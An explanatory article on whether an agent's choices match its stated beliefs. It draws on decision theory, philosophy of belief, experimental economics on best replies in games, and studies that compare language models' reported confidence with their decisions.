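# Agreement between what an agent chooses and what it says it believes

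## What does it mean for a choice to match an answer?

An agent takes an umbrella as it leaves the house. When asked "Do you think it is raining?", it answers "Yes". The choice and the answer agree because each is what one would expect from an agent that believes it is raining. If the agent had left the umbrella behind and still answered "Yes", its choice and answer would have seemed to reflect different views of the weather. This could be because the agent does not mind getting wet, or because it did not mean its answer.

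Researchers in decision theory, the philosophy of belief and experimental economics study whether an agent's choices agree with the beliefs it reports. This agreement matters in practice because people have little besides choices and reports to go on when they want to know what somebody believes. More recently, it has also been studied in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks. A doctor who relies on a model's reported confidence assumes that the model's actions will be consistent with it. "Agent" here covers both people and these programs, and is not meant to imply that a program has or lacks a mind.

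### The umbrella table

A *proposition* is something true or false that an agent can believe or doubt, such as that it is raining. Propositions are not sentences. Galileo would have used Italian to say that the earth moves, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* observes, but an English speaker who agrees with him believes the same proposition. The letter p stands for whichever proposition is at issue.

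An agent can be more or less sure of p. Its *credence* in p is how likely it takes p to be, as a number from 0 (certain that p is false) to 1 (certain that p is true). Its *utility* for an outcome is a number for how much it wants that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which introduces the subject with an umbrella, notes that decision theorists today usually treat utility as a measure of preference, and that the preferences need not be selfish. With the entry's own figures for utility, the case looks like this:

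| | It is raining | It is not raining |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (5) | dry but encumbered (5) |
| Leave the umbrella | wet (0) | dry and unencumbered (10) |

Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. An agent certain of rain therefore does better to take the umbrella (5 against 0), and an agent certain of a dry day does better to leave it (10 against 5). Because the better option depends on p, an observer who knows what the agent wants can infer something about its credence from the option it took. The *decision threshold* is how high the agent's credence in rain must be before taking the umbrella becomes the better option. The next section shows how to calculate it.

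The umbrella and the empty hand make up a *propositional option set*: a set of options whose value to the agent depends on whether one given proposition is true. The words "to the agent" matter. For a swimmer already in a wetsuit the weather makes no difference, and the same two options would tell an observer nothing about her view of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what else has to hold before a belief in rain leads anyone to carry an umbrella. The agent must have one to hand, remember where it is, want to stay dry, and believe that an umbrella will help. (Richard Jeffrey's decision theory treats the options themselves as propositions too, namely the ones that the agent has the power to make true.)

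Suppose an agent must choose between a light umbrella in good repair and a heavy, torn one. The light umbrella is better in rain because it keeps the agent dry, and better on a dry day because it is easier to carry. Decision theorists say that it dominates the torn one. The agent should take it whatever the weather, so an observer who sees this choice learns nothing about the agent's credence in rain. The values of the umbrellas do depend on the weather, but the choice is informative only when the better option in rain differs from the better option on a dry day.

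A choice between bets shows what an agent believes more clearly than a choice about whether to take an umbrella. An agent might be offered a prize if a coin lands heads, or the same prize if it lands tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that preferring the bet on heads suggests the agent thinks heads is likelier, provided that the prize is worth as much to it either way. With umbrellas, the weather is part of the outcome, so someone who enjoys walking in the rain may leave the umbrella behind while quite sure that it is pouring.

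Both cases also assume that the choice does not change the probability of p. Carrying an umbrella does not affect the chance of rain, but some choices do affect the probabilities in the decision table. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. If the columns stand for how long she will live, her choice changes how likely each column is, and an observer can no longer treat that choice as a sign of one fixed set of credences.

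### The answer

A *direct question* asks the agent about p itself, for example "Is it raining?", "Do you think it is raining?" or "How likely is it that it is raining?" The belief or probability that the agent reports in reply is its *elicited belief*. An agent with a credence of 0.4 may properly answer "No" to the first two questions and "40%" to the third. The percentage is much more useful for comparing the answer with a choice, because an agent may answer "No" whether it is nearly certain that it is not raining or quite unsure.

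The probability an agent reports when asked may differ from the credence that governs its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore use separate symbols for the two in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They then ask whether the agent could have made the choices it did if the reported probability were its real credence.

The question and the options must also concern the same proposition. An agent asked at the door whether it is raining might answer "No" and still take the umbrella because clouds are gathering. Its views are consistent, because the answer is about rain now and the choice is about rain during the walk. So a *mismatch*, a choice and an answer that appear to point to different views of p, need not be a fault in the agent.

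### A single match and tracking

*Correspondence* is agreement between an agent's choice and its answer about the same proposition, p. It can mean that the two agree on one occasion. It can also mean *tracking*, in which the choice and the answer change together over many occasions as the evidence for p changes.

An agent's choices can match its answers without tracking them. If an agent carries an umbrella and says "Yes" every day, whatever the weather, an observer who only counted matches would give it a perfect score. Less extreme habits can also produce many matches. An agent that takes an umbrella on nine days in ten and says "Yes" on nine days in ten, with no connection between the two, will still match on 82% of days (0.9 × 0.9 for the days with both, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for the days with neither).

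Tracking allows occasional mismatches. An agent that hates getting wet might take an umbrella whenever its credence in rain is above 0.2, but answer "Yes" to "Will it rain?" only when its credence is above 0.5. When its credence is 0.3, it answers "No" and still takes the umbrella. Over a season, though, it both takes the umbrella and answers "Yes" more often as the skies get darker.

Tracking is more demanding and usually more useful, and researchers have tested language models for it in several ways. Yamin and colleagues require that elicited beliefs be "action-guiding", meaning that the agent's probability of taking each option shifts systematically with the belief it reports. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, gave models trivia questions and a search tool to use when unsure. They tested whether a model searched less often on questions where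 its confidence was higher, without assuming a correct level of doubt at which to search. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask how well an observer can predict a model's choices from its answers, and its answers from its choices. The agent that always carries an umbrella gets no credit on such measures because its behaviour never changes.

### How experimenters put both questions to a language model

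A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text in its *context window*, which holds the user's instructions, any accompanying documents, and whatever the model has written so far. The software then draws one of these tokens, a step called *sampling*. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likelier tokens. At 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, and at 1 it uses the probabilities as computed. With sampling, the same prompt can produce "Yes" in one run and "No" in the next.

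A language model can't physically act, so experimenters describe a case in words and write separate prompts for the judgement and the decision. One case in Smolin and Wilder's study is a 70-year-old man who reports no diabetes and no high blood pressure. The judgement prompt begins "Estimate the probability that this patient has chronic kidney disease (CKD)." The decision prompt gives the same profile and asks the model to recommend for or against a screening test. Both prompts ask the model to reason first and then reply in a fixed format. Screening is worthwhile only if the man has the disease, just as carrying an umbrella is worthwhile only if it rains.

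Smolin and Wilder wrote 16 prompts for every case. In three of them, the model gives a judgement as a number, a range of probabilities, or a phrase on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, it makes a decision. In the plain screening prompt, the model must decide for itself how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a needless test. The remaining 12 decision prompts supply a rule or the stakes, such as a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if he does not. Smolin and Wilder used 500 patients, plus 500 cases from each of two very different fields. In the party game Werewolf, the model either estimates the probability that a certain player is secretly a werewolf or decides whether to vote that player out. The other field was predicting the results of social-science experiments.

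Experimenters usually ask a model for its judgement and its decision in separate context windows. People cannot forget a question they have just answered, and Yamin and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people for their beliefs affected what they did afterwards. Similarly, if a model has just written "30%", that figure is part of the text from which it produces its choice, and agreement between the two may be little more than copying. A fresh window removes the figure and lets the experimenter repeat either prompt many times to measure how often the model takes each option, which is hard with a person who remembers the last attempt.

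A drawback of using separate context windows is that the answer and the choice come from different instances. An *instance* is one run of a model with one particular text in its context window. Smolin and Wilder tested how much this matters with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per field, they sampled five passages of reasoning, then five numerical answers from each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to a single case depended on which passage was in its context window. In a further run, answers and choices generally predicted each other better when both followed the same passage. Some of the mismatches between separate windows may therefore come from two different lines of reasoning, rather than from one instance contradicting itself.

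### Reading a model's confidence

A person's elicited belief is whatever the person reports. Researchers commonly get a number for a language model's belief in one of three ways, and Pal and colleagues used all three.

The simplest way to get a model's stated belief is to ask for it. Researchers have done this by telling a model to finish its analysis with a probability between 0 and 1, then to restate the number with no other text so that software could read it reliably.

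A second reading uses the probability of the answer token instead of the stated number. The experimenter asks for a one-letter reply, T for true or F for false, and looks up the probabilities the model assigned to those letters before the software sampled one. Confidence that the statement is true is then P(T) / (P(T) + P(F)). If T had a probability of 0.6 and F had 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the confidence would be 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

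The remaining method estimates confidence by repetition. Pal and colleagues sampled 100 replies to the same question at temperature 1 and counted how many agreed with the model's answer at temperature 0. Another language model judged whether differently worded replies meant the same thing. If 83 of the 100 agreed, the confidence would be 0.83. Running each question 100 times is expensive, and the team did not use this method for the closed-source models.

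These three readings may not measure the same quantity. A model might reply "T" in all 100 runs, a frequency of 1, and still write "70%" when asked for a probability. The readings also differ in *calibration*, which is how closely probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Pal and colleagues found an average calibration error of 0.43 for token probabilities, 0.13 for stated numbers and 0.12 for repeated sampling, where 0 is perfect. The comparison is rough because they did not apply every method to every task and model.

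Calibration is how well an agent's reports fit the world, whereas correspondence is how well its choices fit its reports. An agent can have either without the other. It could forecast rain very well but always leave its umbrella at home, or forecast badly but act on every forecast.

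## When should an agent that thinks it is raining take the umbrella?

Whether an agent should take an umbrella depends on how likely it thinks rain is, and on how much it minds carrying an umbrella compared with getting wet. Decision theorists combine these by calculating the *expected utility* of each option. They multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the agent's credence in that outcome and add up the results. The agent should choose the option with the highest total.

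### The threshold for taking the umbrella

Suppose that carrying the umbrella lowers the agent's utility by 1 whatever the weather, and that getting wet lowers it by 5. If the agent's credence in rain is c, it loses 1 by taking the umbrella and an expected 5c by leaving it. Taking the umbrella is better when 5c is greater than 1, so the decision threshold is 0.2.

The costs of the two possible mistakes give the same answer. An agent that takes the umbrella on a dry day has wasted 1. An agent that leaves it on a wet day is worse off by 4, because it pays 5 for getting wet and saves the 1 that the umbrella would have cost. The threshold is the cost of acting needlessly divided by the sum of the two costs:

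threshold = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

This formula works for any pair of options where one is better if p is true and the other is better if p is false. With the utilities of 5, 10 and 0 from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's umbrella table, each mistake lowers utility by 5, so the threshold is 0.5. The bet that Smolin and Wilder offered to language models, with four points to gain and one to lose, has a threshold of 0.2.

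The calculation assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and other rules for choosing give other results. *Using arguments for making decisions* (Amgoud and Prade, 2012) describes an agent that ranks its wants without putting numbers on them. The sky is cloudy, and the agent cares more about staying dry than about having nothing to carry. Under the paper's cautious rule, the agent compares how badly each option could plausibly turn out, and it takes the umbrella however weak a sign of rain the clouds are. Under the optimistic rule, it leaves the umbrella at home if rain is uncertain enough. Two agents with the same wants and the same view of the weather may therefore choose differently.

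### The threshold for saying "Yes"

Answering a question is also a choice, and an agent that must reply "Yes" or "No" to "Is it raining?" can make two mistakes. Suppose the penalty is A for a wrong "Yes", B for a wrong "No", and zero for a correct answer. If the agent's probability that it is raining is c, the expected penalty is A(1 − c) for "Yes" and Bc for "No", so "Yes" is better when c is greater than A / (A + B).

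If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the agent should say "Yes" when it thinks rain is more likely than not. The threshold changes if one mistake is worse. Suppose a neighbour asks because she is about to hang out her washing. After a wrong "No" the washing gets soaked, while a wrong "Yes" only delays it, so the agent might count a wrong "No" as three times as bad. It should then say "Yes" whenever its credence in rain is above 0.25.

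*Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) sets out a logic in which an agent believes p when its credence in p is above a fixed threshold, normally 0.5. It also discusses why lower thresholds cause trouble. If belief required only a credence above 0.2, an agent with a credence of 0.3 in rain would believe both that it is raining and that it is not, because its credence in no rain would be 0.7. An umbrella can be worth taking at a credence that low, so the credence at which it becomes worth taking is a poor definition of believing that it is raining.

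Even with a threshold of 0.5, an agent can believe two things without believing what they together imply. Van Eijck and Renne give the example of three horses whose chances of winning are in the ratio 3:2:1. The agent's credence that the winner is horse 1 or horse 2 is 5/6, and its credence that the winner is horse 1 or horse 3 is 2/3, so it believes both. Together these imply that horse 1 will win, but the agent's credence in that is 1/2, which is not above the threshold. An experimenter who combined its two "Yes" answers would wrongly expect it to bet on horse 1 at slightly worse than even odds.

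### Mismatches without a fault

The two thresholds need not be equal, since one depends on how bad it is to take an umbrella or get wet, and the other on how bad each wrong answer is. The table shows two agents whose choices and answers seem to disagree. Both agents lose 5 units of utility if they get wet and 1 if they give either wrong answer.

| | Carrying costs 1 | Carrying costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
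| Threshold for taking the umbrella | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Threshold for saying "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credence in rain | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Expected cost of taking / leaving | 1 / 1.5 | 4 / 3.5 |
| Expected cost of "Yes" / "No" | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| Best choice and answer | take it, say "No" | leave it, say "Yes" |

Neither agent has made a mistake. Each uses a single credence for both its choice and its answer. The agent with the light umbrella thinks it probably won't rain but takes the umbrella in case it does, because it is easy to carry. The agent with the heavy umbrella expects rain but would rather get wet than carry it.

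Faultless mismatches of this kind happen exactly when the agent's credence lies between its two thresholds. The agent should leave the umbrella and say "No" if its credence is below both thresholds, and take the umbrella and say "Yes" if it is above both. At a threshold, either response is equally good. If credences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of mismatches equals the distance between the thresholds, which is 30% for each agent in the table.

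A choice can also match the agent's answer and still be a mistake. If the agent with the light umbrella has a credence of 0.3, says "No" and leaves the umbrella at home, it does worse on average than it would have by taking the umbrella.

### Conditions for agreement

When the agent's credence is outside the gap between the thresholds, its choice should agree with its answer if several conditions hold, each of which can easily fail.

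| Condition | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent wants to stay dry. | An agent that enjoys walking in the rain says "Yes" and leaves the umbrella. |
| It believes that the umbrella will keep it dry. | An agent says "Yes" but expects the wind to turn the umbrella inside out. |
| The umbrella is available, and the agent knows it. | An agent says "Yes" and goes out without the umbrella that it has forgotten is behind the door. |
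| It understands the question and answers sincerely. | A parent who wants the children to go outside says "No" while reaching for an umbrella. |
| It has the same information both times. | At breakfast an agent says that the afternoon will be dry. At noon it sees dark clouds and takes the umbrella. |
| Its choice does not affect whether p is true. | An agent takes the umbrella and answers "No" to "Will you get wet?" |
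| Nothing else depends on either response. | An agent sure of a dry day takes the umbrella to return it to a friend. |

Several of these conditions change the threshold. Suppose that getting wet loses the agent 5 units of utility, carrying the umbrella loses it 1, and the agent thinks the umbrella has a probability e of keeping it dry in rain. If the agent's probability of rain is c, taking the umbrella reduces the expected loss from getting wet by 5ce, so it is worthwhile only if c is greater than 1/(5e). This threshold rises from 0.2 for an umbrella that always works to 0.4 for one that works half the time. If e is below 0.2, the threshold is above 1, and even an agent certain of rain should leave the umbrella behind. The same is true if the agent minds getting wet less than it minds carrying an umbrella.

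Experimenters usually take the condition about sincerity and understanding for granted, so it is easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) points out that psychologists assume their human subjects want to cooperate and know how to follow the instructions. The psychologists are therefore assuming things about what their subjects want and believe before the experiment has measured anything.

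The smoker deciding whether to quit did not meet the condition that the choice should not affect p. Pearl (2013), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, explains the problem with the example of wet ground during a drought. Somebody who finds the ground wet learns something about what made it wet, but somebody who has just watered it does not. Similarly, an agent asked whether it will get wet may have a credence of 0.9 if it leaves the umbrella and close to 0 if it takes it. Asking about the rain avoids the problem, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain.

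An agent may still be sincere when something else depends on its response. If a "Yes" will cancel a picnic it is looking forward to, a wrong "Yes" has worse consequences, and the agent may reasonably want to be surer of rain before saying so. Unless the experimenter knows about the picnic and accounts for it, they may underestimate the agent's credence in rain.

### Chisholm and Geach on belief and desire

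In 1957, Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, and Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts*, both argued that belief cannot be defined in terms of behaviour, however carefully the behaviour is described. On such a definition, believing that it is raining would mean being disposed to do things like taking an umbrella. They objected that no behaviour follows from a belief unless one also assumes something about what the agent wants and what else it believes.

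Geach's example came from Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps a coat handy and plants out more seedlings. Geach replied that the word "gardener" implies what the man wants. A discontented servant who expected the same rain but hoped to ruin the garden would behave differently. Geach also mentioned the writer Samuel Johnson, who once did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter and may have begun by standing bareheaded, waiting for a shower. Nobody could have told from this that Johnson expected rain without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

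Chisholm tried to define expectation in purely physical terms and showed that each repair to the definition brought in another belief or desire. Suppose that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within 25 minutes. We might say that he is in a bodily state that meeting her would satisfy and missing her would disrupt. But Jones might meet his aunt, mistake her for somebody else and be disappointed, so the definition must add that he recognises her. He might be at the railway station but think that it is the bus terminal, so it must also add what he believes about where he is. And if he isn't much concerned about his aunt, or has something more pressing to do, missing her may not disrupt anything, so it must also add what he wants.

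An agent with the right desire and a true belief may still not act in a way that gets it what it wants. In 1946 R. B. Braithwaite proposed that a man believes p if, when p matters, he acts in ways that tend to get him what he wants if p is true but not if p is false. Chisholm objected that some people have correctly believed that the water below Niagara Falls is deep, wanted to survive a trip over the falls, and acted in a way that did not help them survive. Presumably they were wrong about how much deep water would help.

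The same argument applies to answers, because answering is behaviour too. Chisholm considers Karl, a German speaker who sees a fox, mistakes it for a dog, and says yes when someone asks "Hund?" Someone who did not know what "Hund" meant to Karl could not tell from this reply whether he had mistaken the animal or uses the word for foxes too. An observer needs assumptions about Karl's other beliefs to interpret his answer, just as they need assumptions about an agent's wants to interpret its decision to take an umbrella.

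The philosopher U. T. Place, who accepted Ryle's account of belief, thought that this did little to undermine the idea that beliefs are dispositions to behave. He compared belief and desire with voltage and resistance. According to Ohm's law, the current through a wire is the voltage divided by the resistance, so nobody can predict the current from either one alone, but both are still dispositional properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* suggests a similar solution, in which a behaviourist would have to define a whole group of mental terms at once.

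Place's comparison is a good defense of dispositions, but it also shows why a single choice reveals so little. A current of 1 amp can come from 10 volts and 10 ohms or from 100 volts and 100 ohms. Similarly, someone who sees only that an agent took an umbrella can't tell whether its credence in rain was 0.9 and its threshold 0.8, or its credence was 0.3 and its threshold 0.2.

### Why choices and answers usually match

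People infer beliefs from everyday choices all the time, and are usually right, partly because ordinary desires are widely shared. Most people on their way to work would rather arrive dry, and most find an umbrella only a slight nuisance. Even when someone's desires are less predictable, other people often know what they are. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who knows that Jay wants to avoid Sally, and that he has just heard she will be at a party, can predict whether he will go.

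Another reason is that people's credences are often close to 0 or 1. Someone who looks out of the window can usually see whether it is raining. If the agent's credence is 0.98, it should take the umbrella unless carrying it is nearly as bad as getting wet. An observer therefore needs only a rough idea of what the agent wants.

Suppose that over 100 mornings an agent's credence in rain is below 0.1 on 70, above 0.9 on 20, and spread evenly between those values on the other 10. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, its choice and its stated belief should mismatch on about four mornings. If its credences were spread evenly from 0 to 1, they would mismatch on about 30. A high rate of matching may therefore mean only that the questions were easy, and including cases in which the agent is unsure would make the test more informative.

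An agent's choices match its stated beliefs less often when one mistake is much worse than the other. Many homeowners would say "No" if asked whether their house will burn down this year, but still buy fire insurance. Their credence in a fire may be tiny and still be high enough to make insurance seem worthwhile.

### Ramsey's bets

An observer who can't work out an agent's credence without knowing its wants can offer it a choice in which its wants are already clear. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey took this approach in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926 that was published in 1931, after his death (Suppes 2006, *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*). Ramsey wanted to measure belief as a basis for action, and considered the old method of offering people bets "fundamentally sound".

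Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. To an agent that cares only about money and values each penny equally, the ticket is worth its credence in rain multiplied by £1. With a credence of 0.3, the agent should buy the ticket at 20p and refuse it at 40p. The experimenter can set the threshold for buying through the price, whereas the threshold for taking an umbrella depends on preferences that the experimenter has to guess. The experimenter can find the agent's credence by raising the price until the agent stops buying, then compare it with the agent's answer to "How likely is rain?"

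The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a more exact version, in which the agent's credence is the price at which it would buy or sell the bet. The prices for different bets also have to be consistent. Suppose an agent would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for £1.20, and the agent will lose 20p whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. An agent with prices like these has no single probability of rain for its answer to match.

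Money is an imperfect way to fix an agent's wants, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. This produces *risk aversion*, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble that pays the same on average. Suppose that an agent has £100, that its utility is the square root of its wealth, and that its credence in rain is 0.5. It should pay at most £43.75 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, so an experimenter who ignored risk aversion would estimate the agent's credence at about 0.44. For a ticket that pays £1, the most it should pay is almost exactly 50p, so the error nearly disappears. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti recommended small prizes for this reason, but Ramsey had noticed that people may not bother to think about small sums.

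Some people also dislike betting. A person who thinks gambling is wrong may refuse a ticket on rain at any price, and refuse a ticket on no rain as well, so the experimenter can't infer from these refusals how likely the person thinks rain is. A keen gambler may pay too much for both. Others may bet against their real opinion to mislead someone, or to profit from a bookmaker whose prices are inconsistent.

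Bets can also interfere with what they measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a large bet on "I will sleep well tonight", which might keep the person awake. The prize can also lose its value if p is true. During the solar eclipse of 1999, a man in Britain bet that the world would end, and the million pounds he stood to win would have been worthless if it had. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* add that a bet can't reveal a person's credence in something that nobody could ever verify.

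Some of these problems go away if the agent only names the price it considers fair, without placing a bet. But naming a price is also a way of answering a question, so an experimenter who compared it with the agent's stated probability would be comparing two answers, and would learn little about whether the agent acts on them.

Ramsey's solution was to measure the agent's wants along with its beliefs. He began with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose the agent prefers a day at the seaside to a day at a museum, and is offered two gambles. One gives it the seaside on heads and the museum on tails, and the other gives it the reverse. If it has no preference between the gambles, its credence in heads must be 0.5, since with any other credence it would think one gamble more likely to get it to the seaside.

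With a coin of this kind, the experimenter can use the agent's further choices to place other outcomes on a scale of utility. Suppose the experimenter sets the museum at 0 and the seaside at 10, and the agent's choices put a day in the park at 3. If the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed day in the park and a gamble that gives it the seaside if p is true and the museum if p is false, its credence in p is 3/10. No money is involved, so the uneven value of money no longer matters.

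The method still requires an agent that maximises expected utility and makes a long series of choices consistently. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of his measure and treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. He had not expected the measure to be very precise, and said he left some details of the theory unfinished because completing them would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result "only valid to two" (quoted in Bradley 2004, *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*).

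## How often do people act on the beliefs they state?

Experimental economists have measured this with games that people play for money. Two players each choose a move without seeing the other's, and each reports how likely the other is to make each possible move. The *best reply* to a stated belief is the move that would earn the player most on average if the belief were accurate. Experimenters can work it out from the payoffs and check whether the player chose it. They ask for probabilities because a player asked for a "Yes" or "No" might need a different level of confidence to say "Yes" than to act, which could cause a mismatch. Experimenters still have to assume that players want to earn as much as they can.

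### Three experiments

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had 28 New York University students each play a game 60 times with the same partner. Both players chose Green or Red and earned points worth 5 cents each. In the table, Player 1's points come first.

| | Player 2 chooses Green | Player 2 chooses Red |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
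| Player 1 chooses Red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

Player 1 does better when the colours match, and Player 2 does better when they differ. If Player 1 believes that Player 2 will choose Green with probability g, Player 1's expected score is 6g + 3(1 − g) points for Green and 3g + 5(1 − g) for Red. Green is therefore the best reply when g is above 0.4.

Before each choice, the players wrote down the probability that their partner would choose each colour. They earned up to 10 cents for accuracy under a *scoring rule*, a formula that pays most on average for an honest report. A player who gave probability r to the colour the partner chose earned 10 × (1 − (1 − r)²) cents. For a player with a credence of 0.7 in Red, reporting 0.7 earned 7.9 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for reporting 1 and 7.5 cents for reporting 0.5.

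The players chose the best reply to their stated beliefs in 1,272 of 1,680 choices, or 76%. Random choices would have matched 50% of the time. Nyarko and Schotter also calculated best replies to two beliefs that economists often attribute to players without asking them. One is that the partner will repeat their last move, and the other is that the partner will choose each colour as often as they have so far. The players' choices matched each of these only about 55% of the time, so their stated beliefs predicted their choices better. The stated beliefs may not have produced the choices, though, because a player could decide on a colour first and then report a belief that justified it.

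*Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008) found much less agreement. Participants played 14 games with three possible moves for each player, and almost half the time they did not choose the best reply to their own stated beliefs. Choosing at random would have given the best reply a third of the time. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker concluded that people saw the games differently in the two tasks, and thought more deeply about strategy when stating beliefs than when choosing moves. For example, a player might predict that the opponent will see through an obvious move, but then choose as though the opponent were picking at random.

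Agreement was higher still in Rey-Biel (2009), *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, where people played ten games of the same size and chose best replies to their stated beliefs 67.2% of the time. An earlier version of the study, *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, describes 80 students in London, nearly all of whom had never studied game theory. Each student reported how many of the ten people in the other role would choose each move, which may be easier to think about than probabilities. At the end, the experimenter drew one game at random, in which students could earn up to £11 for their move and £2 for their prediction.

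### Why the rates differ

*Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists seven studies in which people acted on their stated beliefs between 52% and 89% of the time. The lowest rate is from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, and the highest is from a 2013 experiment by Manski and Neri in which each player chose between two moves.

Harder games probably account for some of this, but the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Among the listed studies, Hyndman and colleagues found a rate of 66% with three moves and 56% with four, while Ivanov found a higher rate with three moves (68%) than with two (57%). Wolff and Folli's own participants had four options and chose the best reply 68% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choices, but their task was simple. Each of 55 people chose one of four labelled boxes and won €7 if a randomly selected person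 from an earlier experiment had chosen a different box. The best reply was whichever box the participant thought the other person was least likely to have chosen.

Practice helps, even without feedback. Wolff and Folli's participants made 24 such choices without learning how well they had done, and the chance of a best reply rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each choice. This may partly explain why students who played one game 60 times did better than people who played a new game every time.

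People also have less reason to find the best reply when a wrong one loses them little. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, if Player 1 gives Green a probability of 0.45, choosing Red instead of Green loses an average of 0.25 points, or just over a cent. At a probability of 0.9, the same mistake loses 2.5 points. Nyarko and Schotter fitted an equation relating the players' choices to the difference in expected points. It implies that Player 1 would choose Green roughly 52% of the time in the first case and 79% in the second. Counting best replies gives both mistakes the same weight. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) instead divides the expected payoff of the player's choice by that of the best reply, which takes the size of the loss into account.

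Some apparent mistakes may come from wanting something other than money for oneself. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, studied a game in which two players take turns to end the game or let it continue. In the usual version, the players can earn more between them by continuing. People followed their stated beliefs less often in this version than in one with a fixed total. A player who cares about the total, or about the other player, may reasonably turn down the move that pays best. For this reason, the earlier version of Rey-Biel's study used only games with a fixed total of £12, where a player could help the other only by giving up the same amount. But fixing the total seems to have made little difference in his games. Wolff and Folli report that people acted on their stated beliefs 69% of the time in his games with a fixed total and 65% in the others.

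### People who are unsure what they believe

Wolff and Folli suggest that many mismatches happen because people have no settled probability to act on. Someone unsure about the weather may put the chance of rain at 60% during breakfast and at 35% when leaving the house, without having learned anything in between. In Wolff and Folli's model, a person draws a probability at random from a range of plausible ones, once when choosing and again when reporting a belief, and treats each draw as correct.

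Suppose there are two options, and a draw has a probability e of favouring a different option from the one that the person's average belief favours. The choice and the report will agree if both draws favour the usual option or both favour the other one:

probability of agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If e is 0.2, the choice is a best reply to the stated belief only 68% of the time, even though the person acts on every belief they draw. The matching rate therefore falls as people become less sure, however good they are at working out the best reply.

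Wolff and Folli tested for this by showing people between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices before each decision. They were surprised to find that the amount of information made no difference overall, and they developed the model to explain why. Information should make people surer when it agrees with what they already think and less sure when it contradicts it. The data fit this explanation. When the information and the reported belief favoured the same box, the fitted rate of best replies rose from about 74% with little information to 81% with the most. When they favoured different boxes, it fell from about 62% to 47%.

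Wolff and Folli devised their explanation after seeing the data, so they ran two more experiments to test it. In one, they asked people for their beliefs, then asked again seven seconds later without giving them new information. People often gave different probabilities, and the model predicted when they would. The link between uncertainty and mismatches also remained after Wolff and Folli adjusted for how much a mistake would cost.

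### How asking changes the choice

Asking people what they believe may change what they then choose. Rachel Croson reported in 2000 that people contributed less to a shared fund when they first predicted how much others would contribute. Thinking about what others will do may remind people that they can benefit from the fund without contributing.

Asking people for their beliefs does not always change how they play. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, players' choices fitted their partner's average past behaviour 59% of the time when they were not asked for beliefs and 55% when they were, a difference Nyarko and Schotter considered too small to matter. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also found mostly insignificant effects. In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) did find that asking changed play in a repeated game where one player wants to match the other's choice and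 the other wants to differ, but only among players whose possible payoffs were very unequal. When asked for their beliefs, these players behaved more like people who learn from past moves and act on what they have learned. Experiments that ask for beliefs may therefore overstate how often people act on their beliefs when nobody asks.

Paying for both responses creates a different problem, because people can use one payment to insure against losing the other. Suppose somebody holds a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and can earn another £10 by correctly predicting whether it will rain. They think the chance of rain is 60%. Predicting rain gives them a 60% chance of £20 and a 40% chance of nothing, while predicting a dry day guarantees them £10. A cautious person may prefer the £10, and so seem to have bet on rain while believing it won't rain. According to Pęski and Stewart's *Nondistortionary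 Belief Elicitation* (2026), Blanco, Engelmann, Koch and Normann found in 2010 that people hedge in this way in some games.

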